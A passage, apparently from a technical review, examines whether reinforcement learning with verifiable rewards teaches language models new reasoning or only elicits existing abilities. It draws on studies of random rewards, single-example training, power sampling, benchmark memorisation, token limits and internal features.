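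For a token with a probability of 2%, these limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, so clipping soon pulls it back in either direction. For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which it can never reach. Clipping can therefore raise this token's probability if it falls below 68%, but can never lower it. Over many updates, probability drifts towards whatever the model already favoured. This helps if the favoured habit is a good one, as code was for Qwen2.5-Math. Otherwise it has no effect or does harm.

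The experiments support this only in part. With clipping on, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training. With clipping off, it stayed about level, and random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, two of the three ways of avoiding clipping also cut the number of updates to one-eighth, which could itself have reduced the gain. The third, deleting the clipping step, made training so erratic that some runs reached high scores anyway. Shao and colleagues still made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision, and they now say the gains from random rewards do not reflect real improvements in capability.

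Later papers disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes one study that calculated that the clipping bias was too small to carry a signal and found gains in models other than Qwen. The review considers the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training. The habit that training strengthens therefore doesn't have to be writing code, and a model that gains nothing from random rewards on one task may gain from them on another.

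### One training problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the rewards correct but trained on a single problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled 8 rollouts per copy, so the model attempted the problem 1,024 times at every step.

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model started at 36.0% on MATH500 and averaged 17.6% over six mathematics benchmarks. RL on the best single problem raised these scores to 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The researchers chose the problem by first training on the whole set and ranking problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during training, so the method did not save them any data. But the choice hardly mattered, since most of the 14 problems they tried one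 at a time raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more.

One of the most effective training problems asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model could already solve it before this training. It usually got every step right up to the last one, the cube root of 2,048, and 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place, although the answer key listed 12.8. The model mastered the problem in fewer than 100 training steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps afterward. Near the end, its solutions to the sail problem had turned into multilingual gibberish with the right calculation mixed in, while its answers to test questions remained readable and it solved 74% of MATH500.

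A question about a sail can't teach number theory or geometry, but scores rose in every branch of mathematics that MATH500 covers. The researchers also varied what the model was rewarded for on this problem:

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 |
| Answer key 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Answer key 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Answer key 4, a mistake the model sometimes made | 57.0 |
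| Answer key 929725, which the model never produced | 64.4 |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4 |

About 27 of the 39 points therefore required no reward. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to better answer formatting, both in this experiment and in ordinary RL on the full set, but they also found a clear further gain from the sail problem.

As with random rewards, the gain depended on the model. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's MATH500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, but training on the full set raised it even less, to 43.2%. For a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, training on one problem produced a smaller share of the full set's gain. That model could already reason at length, so it may have had fewer easy improvements left. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that RL on one well-chosen mathematics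 problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology.

### Sharpening without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used no training. If RL only makes a base model's more likely answers even more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have the same effect.

A language model gives every complete answer x a probability p(x). Karan and Du raise each of these to a power α greater than 1, then divide by the total so that they sum to one again:

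power distribution: p(x)^α / (the sum of p(y)^α over all possible answers y)

They mostly used α = 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another then becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature looks like the same operation, since it raises the probability of each next token to a power and renormalises. It gives different results because it does this one token at a time, without regard to where each token leads. Suppose that a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and leads to one complete answer. Opening B has a probability of 60% and leads to six different answers, each with an overall probability of 10%. With α = 4:

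| | Weight of opening A | Weight of opening B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Low temperature | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 16% |
| Power distribution | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 | 98% |

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the answers that follow an opening, then raises the sum to a power. The power distribution raises each answer's probability to the same power before adding. In this example, lowering the temperature makes the single most likely answer rarer, whereas sampling from the power distribution produces it almost every time. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning because a model often fails by choosing an attractive early step that has no good continuation.

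Computing the total over all possible answers is infeasible, so the method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything from a random position in the text so far. The algorithm calculates the ratio of the new version's p(x)^α to the old version's, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each one. It accepts the new version if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The procedure doesn't use a checker or a known answer at any step.

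The table compares this method with GRPO trained on the MATH training problems. HumanEval is the set of programming tasks from the Codex study, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The figures are percentages.

| | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
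| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on the mathematics that GRPO had trained on, and it did better on programming. Power sampling also beat GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini, but this means little because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampling at low temperature was enough to get 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained on MATH500.

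Power sampling also kept the base model's coverage. On MATH500 it beat the GRPO model whenever both had more than one attempt, and with many attempts it solved as many problems as the base model. A method can therefore reach high accuracy on the first attempt without losing variety, unlike many of the RL runs that Yue and colleagues studied. Power sampling does take more computing time, because it generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the continuation is uncertain, and they save time by resampling only there.

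These results show that sampling can provide most of the benefit of RL for small models on standard benchmarks. They don't show that RL works by raising probabilities to a power. Researchers have since tested that hypothesis more directly on chess models.

### Had the models seen the test?

The main objection to all three results is that they rely heavily on Qwen models and MATH500, a benchmark that was online before those models were trained. Random rewards, a single example or sampling that favours likely text might only help a model reproduce solutions it has memorised. Power sampling is especially open to this objection because it favours text to which the model assigns high probability, which by definition includes memorised text.

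Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Minerva | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
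| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, most of which nobody could solve without guessing the missing part. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, it got 2% right. The Qwen models had almost certainly seen much of MATH500. They seem to have seen almost none of Minerva, however, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain why a Qwen base model overtook its RL-trained version on that benchmark in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

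The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, such as ten operations in a row on fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300. They gave partial credit for close answers because the correct ones have many decimal places. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers concluded that the earlier gains came from recalling memorised answers, not from Qwen's general strength in mathematics.

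The second half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The ten-step problems were new to the model, but it was also much less confident on them than on MATH500, typically giving its tokens a probability of around 50%. If clipping strengthens habits that the model is already confident in, it would have little effect on these problems, whether the model's confidence on MATH500 came from memorised answers or from well-practised methods. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by reciting stored answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the same problems as different stories, so its method seemed to depend on familiar wording. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

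Either way, the gains are elicitation, since a memorised answer was in the model before RL began. The explanations differ in which ability RL elicits. If it is recall of the test, we can't use a 21-point gain on MATH500 to predict how the model would do on unpublished problems.

### Starting scores that were too low

Some of the gain may also come from underestimating the model's score before RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared RL papers, including those on random rewards and one-example training, against scores that Alibaba or independent testers had published for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the published one. In several, even the score after RL was below the published score for the model before RL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest ordinary causes, such as an unsuitable temperature or prompt, a short token limit, or a program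 that failed to find the answer in the model's reply. They acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the RL papers, because some of the published scores came from prompts with worked examples.

Changing the prompt or sampling temperature can raise a model's score without RL. In the random-reward study, RL raised the score from 49.4% to 70.8%. Karan and Du got 69.0% from the same model without RL by lowering the temperature, although their prompt may have been different. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, a conversation layout that base models had not been trained on. Without the template, the base model did about as well as it did after RL. Shao and colleagues raised their model's score by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt.

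A low baseline is consistent with the claim that these gains were elicitation. It suggests that the ability was easier to elicit than the RL papers implied, and that a better prompt would have brought much of it out. But a low baseline does make RL look more powerful than it was. So does a tight token limit, because a model can then score higher simply by finishing its answers within the limit. Yang (2026) measured this effect separately in *What Outcome RL Buys*.

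### What correct rewards add

A model can therefore gain 20 points or more on a benchmark from RL without learning any mathematics. RL with correct rewards may also have other effects, even where its total gain is only slightly larger. In the random-reward study, correct rewards at first made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code, as the other reward rules did. With further training, the model went back to writing less code, and its reasoning in words became more accurate. Correct rewards also still helped when the researchers gave no reward to answers containing Python.

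The difference between correct and random rewards is clearest on the fresh arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards worked. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues think it learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to long calculations. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the untrained model could not have done this, but the correct rewards must have supplied something that random rewards did not.

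In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for signs of learning inside a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model at 13 checkpoints of RL with correct rewards, testing it on school-level word problems. They planted errors in its calculations and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, so RL had apparently not changed how the model represented such errors. But accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little learning to find. Coverage within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta interpret as proof that the model already had the knowledge. A rise in coverage would more naturally count as expansion, though this one amounts to only three of the 128 problems tested.

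The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a copy of the model on spurious rewards as a control, to show how much of a gain depends on correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) turns the same idea into a test for latent ability. In one experiment, random-reward training raised the score of a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training problems were replaced with strings of random tokens. This worked only when the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, so the prompt supplied information that the reward did not. The instruction also prescribed an answer format, which may account for part of the gain.

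Such a test can reveal a latent ability but can't show that a model lacks one. In the original study, Llama and OLMo models that gained nothing from random rewards improved with correct ones. That improvement could have come from a latent ability that random rewards failed to strengthen, or from something the models learned during training.

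## What twenty RL-trained models gained under a token limit

A thinking model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. If it reaches the token limit first, it usually scores zero, however good the reasoning was. *What Outcome RL Buys*, by Yang, an independent researcher, measures how much of RL's gain comes from finishing within the limit. It compares 20 publicly released RL-trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the thinking models they started from.

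Each model answered every problem eight times. Yang scored the answers at several token budgets from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, including each model's training cap, the longest answer its developers allowed during RL. All 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, so two of the four test sets were MATH500 and 276 problems from contests held in 2025 and 2026. The other two covered physics, one with 300 problems and a harder one with 671. As far as the developers have disclosed, only one model trained on more than a trace of physics during RL.

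### Splitting a gain into three parts

Accuracy at a given budget is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. RL can change either one, which gives two parts of the gain:

finishing = (change in share finished) × (RL model's accuracy on finished answers)

reliability = (starting model's share finished) × (change in accuracy on finished answers)

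The third part, reach, concerns problems that a model finished all eight times and always got wrong. Yang adds up the RL model's accuracy on the problems its starting model failed this way, subtracts the starting model's accuracy on the problems the RL model failed this way, and divides by the total number of problems. Without the subtraction, chance would look like new ability, because a model that occasionally solves a problem can easily fail it eight times in a row.

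To avoid double counting, Yang excludes the problems that the starting model failed when calculating finishing and reliability. The amount subtracted from reach is added to reliability, so the three parts sum exactly to the change in pass@1.

Take an invented test of 100 problems. The starting model finishes all its attempts at 20 of them and is always wrong. The RL model gets 10% of its attempts at those 20 right, which adds 2 points to its overall score. On the other 80 problems, the models do as follows:

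| | Share finished | Right once finished | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| RL model | 75% | 80% | 60% |

Over all 100 problems, the starting model scores 24% and the RL model 50%, a gain of 26 points. Finishing accounts for 0.8 × 25% × 80%, or 16 points, and reliability for 0.8 × 50% × 20%, or 8, which leaves 2 for reach. Suppose also that the RL model always finishes its attempts at 10 of the 80 problems but never solves them, while the starting model gets 10% of its attempts at those 10 right. Losing those correct answers takes 1 point from reach, so reach falls to 2 − 1 = 1 and reliability rises to 9.

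The formulas count improvements that needed both changes as gains from finishing. Counting them as gains from reliability instead would put finishing at 12 points and reliability at 13 in this example. In Yang's data, this choice rarely matters at short budgets. Counting them under reliability reduces finishing's share to less than half of the change in only three cases, all on physics at 16,000 tokens.

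### More answers finished, or more of them right

At budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. The share was 92% on MATH500 and 71% on the main physics set, where the starting models finished only 12% to 65% of their answers. These figures include losses in accuracy as well as gains. Models trained with high token caps often wrote longer answers than their starting models, so at short budgets they finished less often and scored lower.

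An unfinished answer might also mean that the model would have failed even with more tokens. Yang tested this by raising the starting models' limit to 64,000 tokens. The test first used problems where the RL models had finished more often and scored higher than the starting models at 4,000 tokens. On a separate set of answers to these problems, the RL models scored 68% and the starting models 44% at that limit. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the higher limit raised the starting models from 38% to 59%, still below the RL models' 65%. Most of what RL had added at the two lower limits was therefore already within the starting models' ability.

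When each model could use as many tokens as it had in training, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics answers in 16 of the 20 cases. Reliability rose in all 16, adding 3.2 points on average, while finishing more answers added only 0.2. The gains were larger on contest mathematics, which is closer to what the models had trained on. Reliability added about 8 points there in cases where the starting model finished at least 90% of its answers.

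Some of the gain was better presentation. Yang sampled 40 physics problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the RL model had solved more often. On 12, the right and wrong answers differed only in their form or in how the checker had graded them. On another 26, a language model picked out the step that made the RL model's answer right, then looked for it in the starting model's answers. It found the step every time, even among the wrong answers. On 17 of these problems, though, the wrong answers stated the step without carrying it through. No person checked these findings. If they are correct, RL mostly taught the models to follow through on steps they already knew.

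Yang also ran RL on an 8-billion-parameter thinking model, using physics problems with a 12,000-token cap. Its score on hard problems outside the training set rose from 16% to 26%. The share of answers it finished rose from 39% to 69%, while its accuracy on finished answers stayed at 38%. In another run, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but had no effect on 293 other hard problems. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, so they are weak evidence of what longer training would do.

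### Problems that only one model solved

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of the four sets and averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 cases in which an RL model had solved a physics problem that its starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. For 121 of these, the starting model got 56 more attempts and solved 87. Of the other 34, 22 no longer qualified when both models answered again and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, which left 3. Yang read the remaining 23 cases without giving the starting model more attempts and judged 2 to be real. In total, 5 of the 144 cases (3.5%) held up.

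The extra attempts matter because after eight failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 31%. In 18 of the 121 cases, the RL model had solved the problem in at least half of its attempts. The starting model eventually solved 12 of those 18, so in those 12 cases RL had sharpened an existing ability by making rare successes routine.

The definition of reach leaves out some possible gains because it excludes any problem that the starting model never got right but left unfinished at least once. Improvement on these problems counts as finishing or reliability instead. They supplied about a tenth of the gain for models whose starting versions had enough tokens, and about a third for those whose starting versions had too few. Given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved only 43 of the 156 cases of this kind that RL models had got right. Even so, if Yang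 had counted these problems as unsolved, reach would have risen above about 2 points for only one model, ProRL v2.

Like coverage, reach is a net figure that can hide gains and losses. On the harder physics set, Yang gave both models in each pair 24 more attempts at the problems that only one of them had solved. The RL models again solved 162 problems that their starting models still failed, and the reverse was true of 70 problems. Across 19 pairs, this averages about nine gains and four losses per pair, out of 671 problems. RL slightly extended what these models could solve in about 32 attempts.

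The two models with the highest reach on that set, 1.8 and 1.5 points, both received help during RL. Every training prompt for one, QuestA, included part of a reference solution, and most prompts for the other, KnowRL, included hints. But both models also trained on the same hard problems, which may explain their lead just as well.

Yang's main physics set was unlikely to show much reach because it contains only problems that the 8-billion-parameter model from the controlled run could sometimes solve. The harder set has no such filter, but its results were similar. A more serious limit is that nearly all the starting models had learned to reason by imitating stronger models. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training can extend coverage beyond what RL achieves, so RL may have had less to add to these models than to a plain base model.

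### ProRL and longer training

Researchers often cite ProRL, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, as evidence that RL can create new abilities if it runs long enough. Its developers trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for 2,000 steps. ProRL v2 extended this to 3,000 steps, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. The developers periodically replaced the reference model in the drift penalty, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the ProRL team reported broader coverage, mainly on tasks where the starting model had rarely succeeded.

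ProRL v2 was trained with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. With that budget, it finished 99% of its physics answers, compared with 45% for the starting model, and scored 17.8 points higher. Finishing added 20.3 points, reliability subtracted 2.6 and reach added nothing. The apparent loss of reliability is misleading because the newly finished answers were to harder problems. When Yang measured reliability only on problems both models finished, it added 2.3 points and finishing added 15.5.

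The 3,000 steps may still have taught the model more than brevity. The starting model could not finish half its answers within the token limit, and more than a third of ProRL v2's gain came from problems that the starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished. If those problems counted as unsolved, reach would be 6.7 points.

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL with a limit of 32,768 tokens, high enough that running out of tokens should matter much less. ProRL's answers to mathematics problems were shorter, averaging 6,479 tokens compared with 10,422 before RL. But its average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and its final answers varied less between attempts, which suggests that it had become more reliable too. ProRL was also the small model whose gains and losses they counted over thousands of samples. Its second version gained 48 questions and lost 175. Of the 48, 39 were outside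 mathematics, so any new abilities ProRL has are mostly in areas that Yang did not test.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same NVIDIA group, reports that ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps and that its mathematics scores then fell. When the researchers raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512, the model began to improve again. A group of 512 rollouts contains a one-in-a-thousand success about 40% of the time, far more often than a group of 16 does. They attribute the stall to small groups, which leave many correct continuations unsampled, so that an update can accidentally lower the probability of those continuations. They prove that this risk shrinks as groups grow, though only for a single update in a simplified model. In Yang's comparison, too, longer training did not predict greater reach.

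Cheng and colleagues observed a clear gain in coverage after only 200 steps. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. But on most of the mathematics tests, pass@1024 fell, as it had in earlier studies. Formatting may explain part of the BoxNet gain, because the answer has to be a precisely structured list. However, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL still gained coverage on BoxNet after they corrected the format of the starting model's answers.

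Cheng and colleagues also compared how the Qwen3 model solved 240 questions before and after RL, sampling 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from all 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the RL-trained model used binary search in 11 of 16. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model never uses binary search on this question, but the change shows that RL can affect how a model solves a problem as well as how often it succeeds.

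### Formatting and changes inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for RL's effects in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features represent something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. The researchers trained one autoencoder on activations from the model before RL and at every saved stage of training, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

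In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, RL substantially changed only about ten features, mostly near the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step, while those that weakened responded more to the objects and units in a problem.

The researchers then graded answers twice, once requiring the format that RL had rewarded and once accepting a correct answer in any format. They also took the original model, without RL, and artificially strengthened the features that RL had strengthened. The figures are percentages.

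| | Right and in the required format | Right in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before RL, features strengthened | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

RL more than tripled the model's accuracy by the strict measure but added about 3 points by the lenient one, a gain within the margin of error. Strengthening the features had much the same effect as RL, so this early gain was mostly a change in formatting that the model could already make. The gains from format rewards and single training examples had also suggested this.

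Formatting explains less of the gain from RL on harder problems. In another comparison by Du and colleagues, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a model's score on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% it reached after RL. On the harder MATH500, the examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

The researchers also took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This test was easy to pass because a problem was included after a single failure, and the original model solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average. The result shows that apparent gains on individual problems are often due to luck on one attempt, but the test was very unlikely to reveal a new ability.

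Longer training brought a modest gain that formatting can't explain. The Qwen2.5 model had seemed to stop improving because the training schedule was shrinking its updates. When the researchers restarted training with a constant update size for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% before RL. They call this a real improvement in reasoning, but it may be a gain in reliability, since they didn't report how many of the newly solved problems the original model could have solved with repeated attempts.

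They also identified a small set of features that the model seemed to need for arithmetic. Suppressing them after RL cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while suppressing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had added in that experiment. These features gradually faded as the original model wrote an answer, but they stayed active after RL. The original model already had the features, and RL seems to have taught it to keep using them through a long calculation.

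Bangera and Gupta found that a small OLMo model represented planted arithmetic errors in much the same way throughout RL. To check that their method could detect a change, they trained classifiers to tell early stages of RL from late ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.93 from activations at the final answer and close to 0.5 from activations during the reasoning. So later RL mainly affected how this model produced its final answer. But the earliest version they examined had already been through 200 steps of RL, so they would have missed any change before then. In Du and colleagues' model, about 86% of the strengthening of features took place in the first 50 steps.

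## A puzzle family the starting model never solved

Nearly all the experiments so far used mathematics or ordinary programming, which make up a large part of pretraining data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for problems that a model was unlikely to have seen before and could not solve in many attempts. The main starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After RL without example solutions, it solved all of them.

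### A programming language made from a game

Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a row of coloured symbols, called a tape, and the factory accepts or rejects the robot based on its tape. The factory uses two kinds of machine. A puller removes the first symbol and routes the robot by that symbol's colour, while a painter adds a symbol to the end. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare this system to a restricted Turing machine (the standard theoretical model of a computer) that can read only at one end of its tape and write only at the other.

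The researchers turned the game into a small programming language, explained its rules in the prompt and wrote 14 families of puzzles. Their main experiment used a family named HAS, with 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The task in each puzzle is to build a factory that accepts a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A checker ran every program on a set of tapes and marked it correct only if it handled them all correctly.

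Sun and colleagues give three reasons to think pretraining did not cover these puzzles. Solutions to the original game survived only as pictures on old websites, so no model had seen the text version. The researchers also wrote new puzzles instead of reusing the game's own. Finally, they argue that a language with only two kinds of machine requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

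The last reason is weak for HAS. A standard way to search for a run of symbols is to build a finite-state machine that tracks only how much of the run it has matched so far. The starting model could already propose this method. The paper prints the model's answer to a puzzle about the run blue, red, red, red. The model planned a finite-state machine but left out the machine names that the language requires, so the program was invalid. The plan also wrongly rejected a robot at the first symbol that didn't fit, so it would have rejected blue, blue, red, red, red, where the run starts at the second symbol.

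After RL, the model used the right names and, after a mismatch, sent the robot back to a state where a new match could begin. It also relied on the rule that a robot caught in an endless loop counts as rejected. This is only one pair of answers, but it suggests that the model already had the general plan and learned to write it in the new language and to recover from mismatches.

### From partial credit to complete solutions

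At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. The researchers used GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They first rewarded only programs that passed every test, and the model made no progress because GRPO provides no training signal when all 16 programs for a puzzle fail.

They then made the reward equal to the share of tests that a program passed. This partial credit helped at first, but the score levelled off after about 100 steps with hardly any complete solutions. The paper reports the share of complete solutions as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. The score may have levelled off because a useless program can get a lot of partial credit. For example, in a puzzle with a yes-or-no answer, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct.

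The researchers then switched this partly trained model back to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its training attempts succeeded. Then its success rate rose sharply, and further training brought it close to 100%.

Sun and colleagues call this "grokking". The term usually means that a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. But in their experiment, the model was late to succeed even on the training puzzles, so it had not memorised the solutions beforehand.

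The same pattern appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on HAS, and in the Qwen3 model trained on REGEX, a family about more general colour patterns. On REGEX, performance eventually collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. The published settings list a single random seed, so the length of the wait may depend a lot on luck.

The researchers tried two ways to shorten the wait. In the first, they saved successful answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The rise began earlier, but the model then took longer to reach full mastery. In the second, they also showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. The rise again began earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often stuck to its wrong program.

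Partial credit did not work on every family. PREPEND puzzles ask for a program that adds symbols to the front of the tape. On these, the share of tests passed rose slightly, then stopped rising, and the model never wrote a complete solution. These puzzles are harder because painters can add symbols only at the end. One solution is to paint a marker and the new symbols at the end, then move each original symbol from front to back until the marker reaches the front. A program that does only part of this may leave the wrong tape in nearly every test.

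### What zero successes can show

If the model fails a single puzzle 128 times, that is weak evidence that it can't solve it, because we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 2.3%. The evidence from all 100 puzzles is much stronger. After 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that the average success rate was below about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,300. RL therefore multiplied the average success rate by more than 4,000. By the usual definition, this is clearly an expansion at a budget of 128 attempts.

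The starting model may still have been able to produce a solution. Training generated as many programs in 17 steps as this evaluation did in total, and it generated 345,600 over the 450 steps of slow progress. The table shows what different success rates would mean if the rate were constant and the same for every puzzle.

| Success rate | Chance that the evaluation finds no success | Expected successes in 450 training steps |
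|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 8% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 35 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 88% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.35 |

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts could easily score zero in the evaluation, yet it would produce dozens of correct solutions during training. At one success in a million, it would probably produce none. The evaluation can't reliably distinguish these cases, although the difference may determine whether pass/fail training ever starts to improve the model.

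If the success rate after partial credit was below 0.01%, the same evaluation might have found no successes then either. Pass/fail training worked after partial credit but not before it, which is better evidence that partial credit helped, although this compares only one run of each kind. To show with 95% confidence that the starting model's success rate was below 1 in 100,000, the researchers would have needed about 300,000 failures in a row, nearly as many attempts as the model made during the slow phase of training.

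### Why the rise came late and fast

A slow phase followed by a jump can happen without a sudden idea, because learning speeds up as the model improves. Each success makes later ones more likely, and successes are rare at first. At a success rate of 0.01%, a correct program turns up about once every 13 steps. At 1%, there are about eight per step. Early progress is also hard to see on a graph that runs from 0% to 100%, where a hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% looks like a flat line.

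All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump further. The trained model's program for blue, red, red, red specifies 24 routes between machines. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that all 24 must be right and that the model gets each one right independently. If it gets each route right 70% of the time, about 0.02% of its programs work. At 85% per route, 2% work, and at 95%, 29% do. Steady improvement on individual routes would then look like a sudden jump in the share of working programs. But the model may have learned one general rule about mismatches that fixed many routes at once, which would fit Sun and colleagues' view that it discovered a key strategy. Counting correct routes in programs from the slow phase would help distinguish these explanations.

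Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) derived a similar pattern mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They studied a very small network that can already perform each step of a task and only has to learn which step comes next. The network gets a reward only for the final answer. When the task has many steps, this reward at first gives it almost no indication of how to improve.

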